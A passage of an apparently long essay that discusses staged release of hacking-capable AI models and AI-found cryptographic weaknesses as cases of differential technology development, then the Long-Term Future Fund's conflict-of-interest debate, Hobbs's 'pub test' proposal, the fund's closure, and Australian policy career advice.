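The first began in April, when the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

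Anthropic could foresee the effects fairly easily in this case because it could test the model before releasing it. It also controlled the timing, at least until a competitor built an equally capable model. Anthropic changed the order in which people got the same technology. This fits differential technology development if general access counts as the risk and repaired software as the defence.

The head start lasted only about two months, a short time to repair important software and get people to install the new versions. In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called this period "the defenders' window" in an open letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI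 Models Improve* (2026). OpenAI then announced that it would at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So a second company has adopted a similar practice, though it is hard to tell how many attacks either delay prevented.

The second case is post-quantum encryption, which Sandberg had already used as an example of preparing a defence early. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their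 own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Sandberg was right that current encryption would need replacing, but he expected the threat to come from quantum computers, and AI exposed the weaknesses first. The defence still works, which suggests that a forecast can be wrong about the source of a danger and still help people prepare for it, though this was partly luck. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was still under consideration as a standard and no system in use was affected, but the attack shows that AI can damage new defences as well as old ones.

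In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at breaking codes at the best possible time, because the world was already switching to new algorithms. If AI finds the bad ones now, people can reject them before depending on them. The exception, he said, would be if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Green also explains, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but experts may need to examine subtler results.

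The case also bears on the preprint's point about coordination. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported the US government's call for a faster switch. A few companies of that size can speed up a defence across much of the internet, but holding back the attack is harder. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods, but they found weaknesses separately, so a third could too. They also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Keeping the methods secret can allow more time for the switch, but probably not much.

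### Three versions of the abstract

The authors changed how they presented their idea between the 2022 abstract, the December 2023 revision and the 2024 journal article.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Differential technology development | Differential technology development | Risk-sensitive innovation |
| Description in the title | "Responsible innovation principle" | "Innovation governance consideration" | "Leveraging interactions between technologies" |
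| Usefulness late in diffusion | Claimed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risks from synthetic biology and AI | "Potential catastrophic risks" | "Potential risks" | "Risks" |
| Foresight and intervention | "Sometimes viable" | "Sometimes viable" | "Sometimes viable" |

The 2023 wording claims less, because a principle usually tells people what to do, while a consideration is one factor to weigh among others. The 2024 abstract keeps "consideration" when it describes how the idea may inform funding and regulation. It no longer calls the approach "particularly promising" for synthetic biology and AI, and says instead that the approach "can also address" risks from them.

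The missing claim about late diffusion matters because it was the authors' answer to the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. Its absence from an abstract, which is only a summary, does not mean that they abandoned it. None of the three abstracts explains any of the changes. The older name partly survives in the journal article's keywords, which include "differential technological development", the form Bostrom used.

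## Conflicts of interest and public trust in grantmaking

Funders who want to speed up a defence have to choose between projects, and in a small field the people best able to choose often know the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund had this problem. It pooled donations and gave the money to people working to protect humanity's long-term future, which in later years mostly meant reducing risks from AI. According to EA Funds, which ran the fund, it made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. When Hobbs commented in 2020, a small committee of part-time members chose the grants.

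### The draft policy

EA Funds belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA was already drafting a general policy that would bar committee members from proposing grants to organisations they worked for or had a substantial financial interest in. Habryka's draft supplemented that policy and dealt mostly with personal ties. Members would tell their colleagues about some ties, and the fund would publish others when it recommended a grant. The most serious ties would require the member to withdraw from the vote (recusal) or would stop the grant.

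| Member's tie to the applicant | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic or sexual partner now or within the past year | Recusal |
| A substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago, or a shared home | Recusal optional; otherwise the fund publishes the tie if it makes the grant |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together over the past year), or a joint project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure, no recusal |
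| Ordinary friendship | None |

The draft doesn't specify whether members had to disclose a close friendship publicly or only to colleagues. Habryka probably meant publicly, because he told a commenter that he planned to disclose such friendships for a while and let donors judge whether they had led to bad grants.

The committee required recusal for few ties because it expected to give a significant fraction of its grants to people its members already knew. It hoped to compensate by being very open about its conflicts of interest.

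### The dispute over recusal

In the highest-scoring comment, willbradshaw called the draft too lax and argued that a close friendship or an active collaboration should require recusal. Habryka answered that usually only one or two members knew enough about a project to assess it, and that these members were also the most likely to have a conflict. The full committee could spend no more than about an hour on each grant, too little time for one member to pass on everything they knew. If that member withdrew, the others would have to rely on that member's judgment or turn down a good grant. Relying on it would also make the process less transparent, because the votes would seem independent but would mostly reflect trust in the conflicted colleague.

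In May 2020 Jonas Vollmer, who was running EA Funds by 2021, suggested a compromise in which a recused member could still give information about the applicant while the others voted. Habryka replied that in his experience recused people stop arguing for a grant, which makes it much less likely to happen, so applicants would in effect lose out for having got to know the committee. A commenter called Larks worried instead that the policy would achieve nothing if conflicted members ended up making the decision anyway. Larks wanted the other members to research the application themselves, which would also reduce any unfair advantage for people inside the movement.

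Ben Pace defended the draft by quoting the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. If only the best-informed member can spot those successes, recusal is likely to make the fund miss them. But a funder that expects most grants to fail will also struggle to tell from the results whether friendship influenced a choice, so it has more need of a trustworthy process.

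### Hobbs's proposal

Hobbs joined the thread on 12 February and welcomed the draft policy. He said such a policy should lead reliably to good decisions and give people justified confidence in how the fund makes them. He thought the second aim was often neglected, even though much of the potential damage comes from lost trust rather than real misuse of power.

He gave no evidence for this, but a donor survey later that year offers a little. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* reports that some donors wanted to know how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest, and that EA Funds was developing a policy in response. This doesn't show that those donors had lost trust in the fund, though.

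As a benchmark Hobbs suggested the "pub test", which asks whether the patrons of an average pub would think the process legitimate or fishy. To pass it, he proposed the following procedure:

1. A fund member reports any tie that a reasonable person could believe might have influenced the decision.
2. The report goes to a third party within the organisation, who could be a small board, another fund member or someone at CEA.
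3. The third party decides how to manage the tie. The options include recusal, publishing the tie, getting an extra opinion on the grant, and changing nothing.
4. The organisation keeps a formal record, which is confidential by default but available if anyone raises a concern.

Hobbs expected this to take as little as one email exchange. He took the model from the Australian Public Service. Officials there, including those who make grants, declare real or perceived conflicts to their agency head or a senior manager, who decides what to do and records the details.

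His proposal would require members to report more than the draft does, but it is more flexible about what happens next. Much of the thread debated which relationships should lead to recusal. Hobbs's proposal would let members report a friendship without losing a vote, so the fund could learn about many more ties and still use its members' expertise. He also thought the third party could use detailed guidelines like Habryka's and would catch circumstances that no guideline had anticipated.

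The pub test could protect public confidence but lead to worse grant decisions. People in a pub might object to anyone voting on a friend's grant, even if that person understands the project best. Hobbs gave no rule for choosing between public confidence and good decisions in such cases.

Habryka's draft might have failed the test because of its wording alone. One commenter thought its references to drug use and sexual relationships would put off a conservative donor. Habryka defended the detail because more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships that general policies had not addressed. Hobbs's scheme could address both concerns if the fund published a short general rule and gave the detailed guidelines to the third party.

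### A friendship below the threshold

Suppose a fund member has dinner with a friend once a month for three hours. They have never dated, lived together or worked together. The friend applies for $30,000, and the fund member is the only committee member who knows the field.

Under Habryka's draft, three hours a month falls below the guideline for close friendship, so the member can vote without telling anyone. If the dinners lasted an hour longer, the member would have to disclose the friendship. The draft encourages members to disclose a friendship anyway if it seems relevant, and it lists warning signs, such as expecting it to be unusually hard to turn someone down. This guidance is not binding, so the member has to judge their own bias.

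Under Hobbs's scheme, the member asks whether a reasonable person might suspect that the friendship influenced the grant. The answer is probably yes, because the grant gives $30,000 to someone the member regularly has dinner with. The member emails the third party, who might ask an outside expert for a second opinion and let the member vote. Nobody discloses the friendship publicly. If a donor hears about it a year later and complains, the fund can show that it knew about the friendship and how it responded, which it might not be able to do under the draft.

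The confidential report also avoids a problem that HowieL, another commenter, saw in precise thresholds for public disclosure. If the fund publishes every close friendship, a friend whom a member doesn't disclose will learn that the member doesn't consider them close.

A member who dislikes an applicant after years of arguing online might vote against the grant. The draft lists such hostility among its non-binding factors, but Habryka did not plan to write conflict statements for rejected applicants, because the fund didn't publicise rejections. He admitted that this left many decisions without accountability. Under Hobbs's rule, which covers "any relationship or connection", the member would report the connection before the vote, so there would be a record even if the fund rejected the application.

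The scheme is least convincing on how little time it would take. The email is quick to send, but few people understand the project, so a useful second opinion may take longer. If the third party usually decides to change nothing, the scheme adds a record but does little to improve the decision.

### Boards and confidential records

In the thread's first comment, Habryka raised the idea of a small external board and asked whether anyone had experience with one. By the next day he was sceptical. He thought a board would have even less time than the committee, and he had often seen layers of boards in dysfunctional organisations spread responsibility so widely that nobody had a real stake in the outcome and simple tasks took weeks. HowieL replied that a board could help even if it spent little time, because it only had to prevent huge errors, not find the best decision in every case.

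Habryka's objection applies less to Hobbs's proposal, which needs only one person and an email. But choosing that person is difficult. Another fund member would understand the project but would have to judge a colleague, and might know the same applicants. Someone at CEA would be more independent but might have to rely on the conflicted member's account. Hobbs acknowledged that he wasn't well placed to say who had the right mix of context, independence and efficiency.

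Confidentiality is the more serious problem. Three days before Hobbs commented, Larks argued that the fund's donors depend on public disclosure to evaluate it. Larks compared the fund to a company with public shareholders and Open Philanthropy to a privately owned one, because Open Philanthropy advised a few very wealthy donors who had private access to information. Hobbs's records are available if somebody raises a concern, but donors can't raise a concern about a friendship they don't know about. The comparison with the public service is weaker here too, because government records are subject to outside audit and freedom of information laws.

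Publishing every tie can also do harm. An anonymous commenter warned that people might not apply if a grant meant publicising their personal lives, or might feel pressured into revealing something they later regretted. This seems a good reason to keep records of romantic histories confidential. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a shared employer or a joint project, which the third party could publish routinely.

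Nobody replied to Hobbs, so the thread doesn't show how Habryka would have answered him.

### The policy EA Funds adopted

EA Funds' approach differed from Habryka's draft. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, March 2021) mentioned a conflict-of-interest policy, and a reader asked whether it was public. Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks. When the reader asked again in January 2022, Vollmer posted a "beta version" of the internal policy and explained that EA Funds was short of staff.

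Under that version, a fund manager reports a potential conflict to the fund's chair without having to disclose the kind of relationship. By default, the manager withdraws from the discussion and the vote but can still offer information or an opinion, as an outside referee would. This is close to the compromise Vollmer had suggested in 2020. The policy also partly accommodates Habryka's worry. If recusal would make it hard to reach a good decision and no other suitable grantmaker can take over, EA Funds prefers an evaluation by the conflicted manager to no evaluation, after its executive director and the fund's chair have discussed the case.

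Like Hobbs's proposal, the policy covers perceived as well as actual conflicts, gives donor trust as a reason for avoiding them, and sends reports to a designated person instead of the public. But it makes recusal the default and doesn't require the formal record that was Hobbs's main safeguard for later scrutiny. Nothing shows that his comment influenced the policy, and Vollmer had his own reasons for wanting a restrictive one.

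Keeping a conflict of interest policy secret is harder to justify than keeping individual ties secret. In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, Kaufman (2023) noted that the EA Funds website repeatedly cited its policy without linking to it. He argued that publishing a policy lets people worried about a situation check what the organisation was supposed to do. Peter Wildeford of the think tank Rethink Priorities responded by sharing his organisation's policies, but expected the real value to come from detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules.

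Later advice on CEA's website comes closer to Hobbs's position. In *COI policies for grantmakers*, Wise (2023) suggests that grantmakers disclose friendships without having to recuse themselves, and that they have someone to consult privately when unsure. Wise also tells them to consider how a decision looks from outside, which is much like the pub test.

### The fund's closure and its successor

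The fund's closure also created a conflict of interest. Its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding programme that Habryka had started while he was still a manager of the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that Lightcone waived its fees of 3% and 2% on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The other quarter, about $1 million, went to a successor as a seed grant. The managers' share was therefore up to about $3 million, and the waived fees were worth up to about $150,000.

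The waiver and the public explanation would help with the pub test, but they don't remove the whole conflict, since a new programme also benefits from having more money to distribute. Hobbs's procedure would require somebody without a stake in Lightcone to decide whether the waiver was enough.

EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026. It promises quarterly reports and describes the new fund as "transparent by default", but didn't mention conflicts of interest in the launch announcement. The organisation's internal policy probably still applies. Unlike the old committee, the new fund has a full-time head and is hiring a full-time colleague, so lack of time is a weaker argument against careful checks. But recusal could be awkward in such a small team, because the junior colleague might have to decide on an application from the head's friend. The director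 of EA Funds could then act as Hobbs's third party.

EA Funds will leave private grants out of its public database but include them in aggregated reports. It could report conflicts of interest in the same way, by publishing how many ties its staff reported and how often they recused themselves. Donors still couldn't check a particular grant for conflicts, but they could see whether anyone was using the policy.

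### Policy careers in Australia

In careers advice to a philosophy major, Hobbs wrote that even a few months of excellent work in a relevant job can demonstrate competence better than a prestigious course. He thought law and international relations graduates were common in policy roles mainly because so many of them applied. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had also hired engineers, physicists and philosophers.

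He recommended taking a first job even in a less appealing department, because moving between departments is easy. After a few years, most departments will help pay for a postgraduate degree or give unpaid leave for one, and by then employees know better which skills they lack. He would recommend a three-year law degree only to someone who was passionate about law and wanted to work directly on legal issues.

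Hobbs's remark about the demand for economics skills worried the student, who was weak at maths. The student was also more excited by law than by public policy, and could get government income support for the law degree but not for the policy master's. Hobbs had acknowledged that he wasn't sure how all the factors would work out in the student's case.
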